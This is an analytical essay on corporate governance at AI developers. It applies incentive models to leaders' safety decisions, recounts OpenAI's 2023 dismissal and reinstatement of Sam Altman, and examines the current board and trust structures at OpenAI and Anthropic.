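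The principal might respond by rewarding only the tasks it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show why this can backfire. In the main version of their model, an hour of work is equally tiring for the agent whichever task he spends it on, so a larger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and the best contract can be a fixed wage even when one task can be measured well.

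Holmstrom and Milgrom use proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores to illustrate the problem. Critics expected this to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her performance rating, so that their scores no longer measured even the skills the test covered.

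Revenue at an AI developer is easy to measure, like the test scores in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teacher pay, while the benefit of an extra month of safety testing may never show up in any measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about pay, but a threat to dismiss the leader if revenue falls short gives him the same kind of incentive. This can affect even a leader who cares about safety, because his time, his best researchers and the company's computing capacity are all limited. Judging him on a crude safety measure as well, such as the number of tests a model passed, could help if the measure tracked real danger, but it could also lead him to choose easier tests.

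Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe two other remedies. The first is to restrict the activities that compete with a task the principal cannot measure, which they treat as a substitute for rewards. A rule that no model may be released until certain tests are complete works this way, because it removes the gain from skipping them. The second is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. A developer could thus give a head of safety a secure job whose pay does not depend on revenue. But releasing a model is a single decision with both commercial and safety consequences, so somebody still has to weigh them together. If that person is a chief executive under pressure over revenue, the separation only partly achieves its purpose.

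Investors can also change what they reward. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem and study how that choice interacts with how the stock market evaluates the company. The leader of an AI developer might neglect safety to pursue growth one year and to pursue margins another.

### Pressure for short-term results

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that a leader can have reason to boost today's figures at the future's expense even when sophisticated investors know this happens. In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year. Investors cannot observe this directly, but they expect it and discount reported earnings accordingly. If one manager stopped, investors would still discount his figures and underestimate his firm's earnings. All managers would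 be better off if none inflated earnings and investors expected none to, but each would then have a reason to start inflating them.

Stein's formula for how far managers go is

c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here c′(b) is what managers give up next year for the last dollar they add to this year's earnings, and r is the discount rate. The weight on the current share price is π, which rises with the threat of a takeover or the need to sell new shares, and α is the weight investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. With a discount rate of 10%, managers who cared only about the long run would give up at most $1.10 of next year's earnings for an extra dollar this year. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, for example, they give up as much as $1.83.

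In Stein's model, managers cut investments that outsiders cannot distinguish from ordinary running costs, because cutting something visible, such as a new factory, would not mislead investors. Some safety work fits this description. An investor may see total research spending but cannot tell whether a team spent two months on careful testing or wasted them. The theory therefore predicts that a developer seeking new funds will cut testing time and staff attention before it cuts a well-publicised safety institute.

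Stein expected start-ups to face less of this pressure, because their current earnings predict little about their future. In the formula, a lower α weakens the pressure, and with α at zero the figure falls from $1.83 to $1.22. This may have protected AI developers while they had little revenue, but it would protect them less as they grew. Investors in a young developer can also use other current signals, such as user growth or a new model's test scores, which a leader can improve by releasing early.

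The economist Michael Jensen, whose views Stein disputes, thought that pressure from capital markets keeps managers from spending shareholders' money on projects of their own. On this view, complaints about short-term pressure are self-serving. Stein accepts that there are arguments on both sides, but he points out that companies may invest too little even if their share prices rise when they announce new investments. If managers demand unusually high returns before they invest, any investment they announce is especially good news. Similarly, a rise in a developer's share price after it delayed a release for safety would not show that it delayed often enough, because a leader under pressure might delay only when the case for delay was overwhelming.

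### When seeing the decision does harm

A board worried about any of these problems might ask to see more of what the leader does. In the model in Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), information about the consequences of an agent's actions helps the principal, but information about the actions themselves can lead the agent to ignore what he knows and act the way people expect an able agent to act.

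Prat gives a numerical example, restated here in terms of releases. Release and delay are equally likely to be right, and each leader receives a signal about which one is. Half of leaders are able, but no leader knows whether he is. An able leader's signal is always correct when release is right, but is only a 50/50 guess when delay is right. Other leaders' signals are 50/50 guesses in both cases. A "release" signal therefore raises the chance that the leader is able from 1/2 to 3/5, while a "delay" signal lowers it to 1/3.

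Suppose the board sees a leader's decision and whether it was right, and expects leaders to follow their signals. After a release, the board puts the chance that the leader is able at 2/3 if he was right and 1/2 if he was wrong. After a delay, it puts that chance at 1/2 if he was right and zero if he was wrong. Releasing never makes him look worse than delaying would have, so every leader wants to release whatever his signal. The board can then expect a correct decision at most half the time, and it learns nothing about the leader's ability.

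If the board sees only whether the decision turned out well, it puts the chance that the leader is able at 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. He therefore does best by following his signal, and he is right 5/8 of the time. The board gets better decisions and also learns something about his ability.

The effect depends on which skill makes able leaders stand out. If it were recognising danger instead, leaders would be inclined to raise alarms. When able leaders are better at both tasks to a similar degree, as in the earlier illustration, learning the outcome is enough to keep leaders honest, and seeing the decision as well helps the board judge them. Prat finds that the more reliably a principal observes consequences, the more of the agent's actions it can safely observe. In his example of health reform, the provisions are visible at once but the effects take years to appear. Safety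 decisions about rare disasters are a more extreme case.

His remedy is hard to apply at an AI developer. The board will know whether a product has been released, and waiting to see the consequences of a dangerous release defeats the purpose of oversight. A board could still keep some internal deliberation private, so that people are not punished for arguing an unpopular side. Prat quotes the US Supreme Court's 1974 observation that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". But keeping deliberation private also protects a leader who has no good reasons for a decision.

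Prat's outside evidence is suggestive at best. He cites 1992 research that found pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds' strategies more closely. This fits his prediction, but the two kinds of fund may also differ in their clients, costs or managers.

### Hiding incidents

A leader can also try to hide an incident from the board. Successful concealment leaves little evidence, so the argument here rests mainly on incentives. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the board's inference, that the board will dismiss the leader if he discloses an incident. Suppose also that if he hides it, the board finds out with probability 1/4. If discovery brings only the same dismissal, he does better by hiding it.

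The board could punish concealment more heavily than the incident. With a 1/4 chance of discovery, the extra penalty would have to be more than three times as bad for the leader as losing the job, which is hard to achieve without legal liability or the loss of past pay. The board could instead promise to keep more than three-quarters of the leaders who disclose an incident. But once a leader has confessed, the board may do better by dismissing him, and a leader who foresees this will not trust the promise. Better detection makes both methods easier. If the chance of discovery rises to 1/2, the extra penalty only has to be worse than losing the job, or the board only has to promise to keep more than half of the leaders who disclose.

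A leader who hides an incident can make the underlying danger worse. Pausing the model, restricting its users or warning other companies would reveal that something had happened, so the leader has a reason to avoid these steps. The fault may then go unfixed, both in that model and in similar systems elsewhere.

A leader who expects employees or outsiders to reveal an incident has a reason to disclose it first. Boards may also treat a lack of candour as an offence in itself, as OpenAI's board did with Altman. That could encourage disclosure, but only if leaders believed they would not also be dismissed for honestly reporting bad news.

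### Observations that would test these predictions

Behavior that fits each prediction could also have other causes. A developer that releases a model against its testers' advice just before a board vote may be responding to a competitor's launch rather than to the vote. The most useful comparisons are between similar decisions made when the leader's job was more secure and when it was less secure, but researchers would need internal records to make most of them. The pauses of 2026 and the experience of other hazardous industries offer partial tests.

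| Condition | Expected distortion | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board favours release, and the leader's position is insecure | He releases despite evidence for delay | He overrides testers' advice to delay more often when a retention decision is near | He overrides it equally often when secure |
| The board favours caution, and the leader's position is insecure | He delays models he thinks are fit for release | Internal tests clear a model, and he later releases it unchanged with no new evidence | The delay leads to new safeguards or uncovers a fault |
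| The board sees the results of releases but not of delays | A leader slightly behind his likely successor gambles on a release | Struggling leaders delay more once outsiders can test withheld models | Such testing makes no difference to them |
| The leader's pay or job depends on revenue | Attention moves away from safety work | Safety's share of staff and computing falls after the board tightens revenue targets | The share holds steady, and testing is as thorough as before |
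| The company needs new funding, and investors rely on current results | It cuts safety work that investors cannot see | Testing time shrinks before a funding round while publicised programmes survive | It protects testing time and cuts visible spending |
| The board sees decisions long before their consequences | The leader does what people expect of an able leader | His decisions match expectations even when internal evidence points the other way | His decisions follow the internal evidence |
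| Disclosing an incident is likely to cost the leader his job | He hides incidents and avoids pauses that would reveal them | Leaks or outside investigators repeatedly reveal incidents that managers already knew about | Managers promptly report incidents that outsiders would probably have missed |

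## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

Much of the best evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit, tried in spring 2026, in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The witnesses spoke under oath, but they were recalling events from about two years earlier, and several had interests of their own. When Ilya Sutskever, who had written the argument for dismissing Altman, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Other details come from interviews with Helen Toner, a director who lost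 her seat, and from press reports that often rely on unnamed sources.

### The board and its evidence

Three directors had left the board in 2023, and six remained. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair), and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority of the board could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Since Brockman was Altman's ally, removing Altman required the consent of Sutskever and all three independents.

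Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the three departures brought that about. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive gradually gets a friendlier board. Altman had overseen the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier, yet his board had become less friendly. The timing of the dismissal therefore depended on which directors had left as well as on what Altman had done.

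Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI every day. He said he had not met Toner or McCauley often in 2023 and found it hard to assess how well they knew the company's operations. The independent directors fit the description of lay overseers. They could judge whether Altman had told them something, but they needed insiders to learn what he was doing elsewhere in the company.

According to Toner's account in Gizmodo, two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman and did not believe he could or would change. They showed the board screenshots of what they regarded as lying and manipulation. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo.

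In the resulting 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was appropriate. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi draws on an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation and puts the material at about seventy pages of Slack messages. The two counts may cover different sets of documents.

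Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had checked very little of what she told him. For example, he wrote in the memo that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to other people he named in the memo as witnesses, because, he said, it had not occurred to him. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he did not know whether they had. He said later that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

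This weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Screenshots still show what somebody wrote, but the person who selects them can leave out messages that would explain the rest. If the two executives Toner described were Murati and Sutskever, the board also had fewer independent witnesses than it might have thought, because their complaints and the memo would have been largely the same evidence.

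Toner's seat was in question too. In October 2023 she had published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that Toner alleges Altman then tried to force her out by "lying to other board members". If Altman had replaced her with an ally, his opponents would have been one vote short. The other directors may have taken the episode as a direct test of his honesty, but it also gave Toner a personal reason to want him removed.

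### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, the directors dismissed Altman by video call at about noon in San Francisco and announced the decision soon afterwards. They said in a statement that he had not been consistently candid with them and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had little notice. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, as did three senior researchers.

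Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. In a call after the dismissal, the board pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, according to *New Yorker* passages quoted by thezvi. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not recall this, but he did not deny it.

On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft and several investment firms, including Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital, were reportedly pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but then missed a deadline to do so.

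The board also spoke to Anthropic about a merger that weekend, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and thought the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. In a reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and disputed his recollection of the other directors' views.

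At another meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think it was true then. Toner's answer follows from a duty to the mission rather than to the company, although critics of mission guardians argue that such reasoning can defeat its own purpose.

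On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning. Shear said he would investigate why the board had dismissed Altman, which suggests that even he had not received a full explanation.

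On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues to run a new AI research team. Most of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever also publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.

On Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers also became a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her during the dispute.

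### Candour, management and safety

The directors' main stated reason was Altman's lack of candour. At the trial, Toner described a pattern rather than a single cause, citing "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). She had given examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that on several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman has denied deceiving the board.

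These examples differ in strength. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* finds that the ChatGPT launch does not clearly show misconduct. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to succeed, so a chief executive might honestly have thought it too minor to raise with the board. Toner has sometimes explained the episode without alleging deceit. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, she said it showed how quickly such companies make decisions under competitive pressure. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because the board had few other ways to find out whether OpenAI was following them.

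A second set of complaints was about how Altman managed people. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman told executives conflicting things and turned them against each other. In one example, Altman gave Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, incompatible accounts of how the company would be run. Toner said that executives had used the term "psychological abuse". According to Republic World, Sutskever said at the trial that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence. On this view, a leader whose senior staff cannot trust what he tells them will have trouble running any careful project, which is plausible but not specific to AI.

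The most specific safety complaint in the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in early November 2023. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not checked this with Kwon. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and that he now realised he had never really known whether Altman wanted it to. In a separate case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the panel had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it in 2024.

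The board might have learned little even from a completed review. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports Toner's testimony that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A breach of the review process would mostly have been evidence of whether Altman respected rules, not of how dangerous a particular model was.

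Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, reportedly said that her concern was not mainly safety. Early press reports also suggested that a secret research breakthrough called Q* had alarmed the directors, but Toner called this "totally false" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview. The directors dismissed Altman because they had concluded that they could not do their job with a chief executive whose word they could not rely on, not because they opposed a particular release. A lay board can reasonably act on this, since comparing what a leader said with what he did takes no technical knowledge, though it does take someone willing to check.

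### Why almost everyone signed the letter

Well over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a demand that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Counts range from nearly 670 of about 700 employees to 745 of 770, probably because people kept signing. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way".

Employees had one financial reason to care about the dismissal. Thrive Capital was about to lead a deal that would let them sell shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the deal at risk, but it went ahead after Altman returned. It is hard to know how much this mattered to individuals. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own equity, although his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth.

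Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, which OpenAI's founders had designed to be independent of investors, but it supplied much of the company's money and computing capacity. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave credible. The offer also meant the directors could no longer expect to keep Altman away from OpenAI's researchers by refusing to reinstate him, because the researchers might soon be working for him at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them.

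That prospect persuaded some people who cared about safety to sign. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that she signed because a move to Microsoft looked worse for safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and at the trial he still stood by writing the memo. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and that they believed the only options were his return with a new board or the end of the company.

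The letter gave the directors strong evidence about the consequences of dismissing Altman but much weaker evidence about Altman himself, because most employees had reasons to sign whether or not they trusted him. Employees were also watching one another sign, and once most had signed, refusing meant standing out in a company that Altman would probably soon be running again. If they had decided independently, hundreds of signatures would have been strong evidence about him even if trust made each person only slightly more likely to sign.

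Signing also committed nobody to leaving, because the letter stated only that signatories "may choose to" resign. Some would surely have stayed if the board had held out, and Microsoft might have found it difficult to absorb 700 people. But the directors would have had to risk the company to find out how many would leave. In the earlier worked example of dismissal, even proof that a leader was careless did not justify removing him once the chance of a mass resignation passed 65%. On Friday the directors probably thought that chance was small, but by Monday they had strong reason to think it was above 65%.

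### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation that Altman had accepted, and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the investigation's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board the same month.

A finding that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman leaves open whether they had good reason to. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, without showing that he did anything that required dismissal.

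OpenAI published no full report. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not explained how the lawyers reached their conclusion and had not shared the report inside or outside the company, according to The Decoder. The *New Yorker* later reported that there was no written report. Altman said the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell which of the memo's claims the lawyers tested or what they found about the safety reviews.

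The directors who oversaw the review had joined under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis. These circumstances justify caution about the result but do not show bias. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he felt unable to judge the investigation itself.

### What happened to safety work afterwards

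Three other directors joined the board with Altman in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had much more experience of running and advising large organisations than the directors who had left, but none was an AI safety specialist. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who does specialise in AI safety, joined the board in August 2024.

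Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. The company had set it up in July 2023 and promised the team a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by then. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing capacity and that safety had come second to new products. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI.

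The failed dismissal may have contributed to the later departures of Sutskever and safety researchers from OpenAI, but other causes would have produced much the same departures. The directors most willing to confront Altman over his conduct had lost, and researchers who shared their worries could reasonably conclude that nobody would now take their side against him. But OpenAI was also growing quickly and had more products to sell, which would have put pressure on computing capacity under any board. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Safety researchers had also been leaving over similar disagreements years before, and some of them founded Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman explaining the exits by saying "My vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety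 work. If he is right, the conflict existed before November 2023, and the board's defeat at most determined who would leave.

The public record probably contains less criticism from departing staff than they would have offered freely, because until May 2024 OpenAI used exit agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. Altman said he had not known about the clauses, although The Decoder notes that he had signed contracts that allowed them.

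### Was the board right?

One reading is that the directors were right about Altman but handled his dismissal badly. There is strong evidence that they prepared poorly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. The directors publicly accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, and chose an interim chief executive who was soon working to bring him back. Complaints had reached them weeks earlier, so they had time to check the main claims, ask executives for signed statements, and prepare an explanation for staff and Microsoft.

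Secrecy explains some of this. Anyone the directors consulted might have warned Altman, who could then have tried to change the board before it voted. But the directors could have written down a few well-checked examples without that risk and published them on Friday afternoon. In November 2026, Toner said on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that of course she would vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also argued that the situation is bad if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and she favours structures that involve more people.

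Those who think the board was wrong can point out that its case depended heavily on information from Murati that Sutskever did not check. Some of Toner's examples have innocent explanations, and the lawyers did not find that Altman had to be removed. Murati's and Sutskever's later support for his return is weaker evidence against the board's decision than it looks. Sutskever's stated reason was the danger to the company, so he had changed his mind about the consequences of dismissing Altman, but not necessarily about Altman's honesty. Murati could have reasoned the same way.

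A third view is that no board could have won, however good its case. Within a day, investors wanted Altman back, staff had a lot of money at stake, and Microsoft could hire them all. On this view, the directors' formal authority gave them very little power even before they used it. But the threat of staff leaving took three days to reach full strength, and during that time the directors gave staff almost no reason to side with them. The episode therefore cannot show what a well-explained dismissal would have achieved.

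The evidence best supports the directors' complaint that Altman was not candid. Several people who worked closely with him thought, independently of the board, that he was dishonest, and one of the directors' central complaints, about safety reviews, concerned facts they badly needed. There is much less evidence that his leadership was making OpenAI's models more dangerous. Any judgment about whether better preparation would have been enough is close to a guess.

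Some of these questions could still be settled. Researchers could compare the safety panel's records of which models it had approved, and when, with the board's minutes of what Altman had said about them. If the two disagreed repeatedly, and no honest mistake explained it, the directors' central charge would be correct. WilmerHale's interview notes could show whether executives other than Murati and Sutskever described the same conduct firsthand. To learn whether any board could have prevailed, researchers could survey the people who signed the letter, anonymously, on whether they would have signed after reading the memo. Microsoft's internal plans should also show whether it was ready to hire 700 people and what it planned to do about OpenAI's computing capacity if the board had refused to back down.

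## What can the boards and trusts of today's developers stop?

OpenAI's directors had full legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not keep him out. OpenAI has since reorganised, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market with an unusual structure of its own. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a particular release, while Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's directors but has no vote on what they decide.

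### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit whose directors dismissed Altman, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, the Foundation appoints every director of the company, can veto major transactions, and can block any of the company's "actions relating to safety and security" through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

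Under the conditions OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general, the SSC can order extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's safety framework would allow the release. This matters because a framework covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a committee that could only enforce the framework would have no power to act on a new danger.

A veto can only stop things the company wants to do. The SSC cannot hire safety researchers or give them computing capacity, though it could refuse to approve a release until management did. It also has to find out about a problem in time, and even Zico Kolter, the committee's AI safety specialist, depends on OpenAI's staff to tell him which tests they ran. Kolter joined the board in 2024 and was the committee's chair when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole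 Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency.

The Foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, according to Fried and Reiter. Kolter was the exception at the time of the restructuring. So at most one member of the SSC has no responsibility for the company's commercial plans, and the others may have to block a release whose budget they approved as company directors. The overlap helps the Foundation's directors learn of the company's plans early, at its board meetings. But it also makes the Foundation's power to replace the company's board hard to use, because nearly everyone voting would be deciding whether to keep their own seat.

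The company's board can dismiss Altman, who is himself a director. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Investors cannot remove them, and an attorney general could do so only by showing that they had breached their duties to the charity. Little has changed in this respect since 2023, and the staff can still leave. Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring does little to reduce the risk of a similar crisis.

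The law on what the directors may consider has changed. Fried and Reiter write that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests entirely on safety and security matters. On other matters, they may put the mission ahead of profit but don't have to. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model therefore doesn't need to show that the delay is worth its cost to shareholders, whereas a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation might feel obliged to.

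The rule probably constrains directors less than it seems to. Somebody has to decide whether a question is about safety, and a launch date can look like an ordinary business matter until a tester objects to it. A director could also sincerely believe that OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity requires it to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that this takes revenue. He could then approve a release for that reason, even though the rule forbids him to approve it for the investors' sake.

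### Anthropic's shares and the people who vote them

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the company separates control of most shareholder votes from control of the board. It does this mainly through two individual shares, neither of which carries any right to profits.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on |
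|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

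The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four people can therefore control the outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

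The founders also own Class A shares, which they may vote as they like. Financial Express reports that each founder will personally hold 1.6% of the total voting power after the listing. The seven holdings total about 11%, which brings the founders' combined share of the general vote to roughly 61% if they all agree. Their financial interest is large, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

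The trust elects and can remove the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the authorised seats, and shareholders elect the rest. In September 2026 the board had seven seats, one of them vacant, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The trust must therefore control at least four seats. If the vacant seat is a Class T seat, the trust elects the seventh director. Otherwise shareholders do, and the founders can outvote all the others combined.

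An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss Amodei, even after it had appointed most of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit reads the prospectus the same way. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust chooses most of the board, so it could elect directors who wanted him gone or replace those who refused to act. On a board of four Class T directors and three others, all four would have to agree if the other three supported Amodei. Altman's opponents on OpenAI's board likewise needed all four of their votes in 2023.

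The extra step slows the trust down, which may be useful. Five trustees who hear something alarming cannot remove the chief executive the same day, so they have time to check it. But the step also leaves them further from the information they need. Directors depend on managers to learn what a model can do, and trustees depend on both directors and managers to learn whether the directors are asking. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of the trust's original design, the trustees had a right to advance notice of some actions that could significantly alter the company. Notice helps, but a model release is unlikely to count as such an action unless the charter is read very broadly.

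Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan knows an industry in which regulators demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, but neither man is an AI specialist, so both count as lay overseers. OpenAI's SSC can block a release on its own, but no reported provision gives Anthropic's committee that power. It would have to persuade the rest of the board or the chief executive.

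Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations to the board. Anthropic's audit and pay committees have only independent directors. A manager who helps to suggest candidates can influence a board without electing anyone, much as Hermalin and Weisbach's model of bargaining over vacant seats would predict. The trust can ignore those suggestions when filling its own seats, but it would need another way to find good candidates.

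If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not elect. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, so Anthropic's investors could not quickly replace even the directors they had elected.

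### Who can end Anthropic's trust?

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that Anthropic's investors held a "kill switch". A large enough majority of stockholders could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. This power was part of the original design. Lawyers who advised on the trust explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that stockholders could override it by a supermajority, and that the required share of votes would rise over time. The trust's founders expected it to need corrections early on and wanted it to become harder to change as the stakes grew.

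The listing seems to have taken the power to end the trust away from outside investors. If the Class F share counts in a vote to end the trust, they cannot win a majority, because the founders start with 50.1% of the vote. The founders' own Class A shares leave everyone else with about 39%. The blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. That fits an earlier Business Standard report that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate questions. The trust's share has its own amendment conditions, so the process may be more complicated than a general vote.

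On thezvi's reading, the power to override the trust still exists but has passed to the founders. Fried and Reiter valued that power because it would deter the trustees from doing great damage to investors. Now it protects management instead. The trustees' main job is to choose directors who will supervise Amodei and his senior colleagues, but four of the seven founders can direct the share on which the trust's survival may depend.

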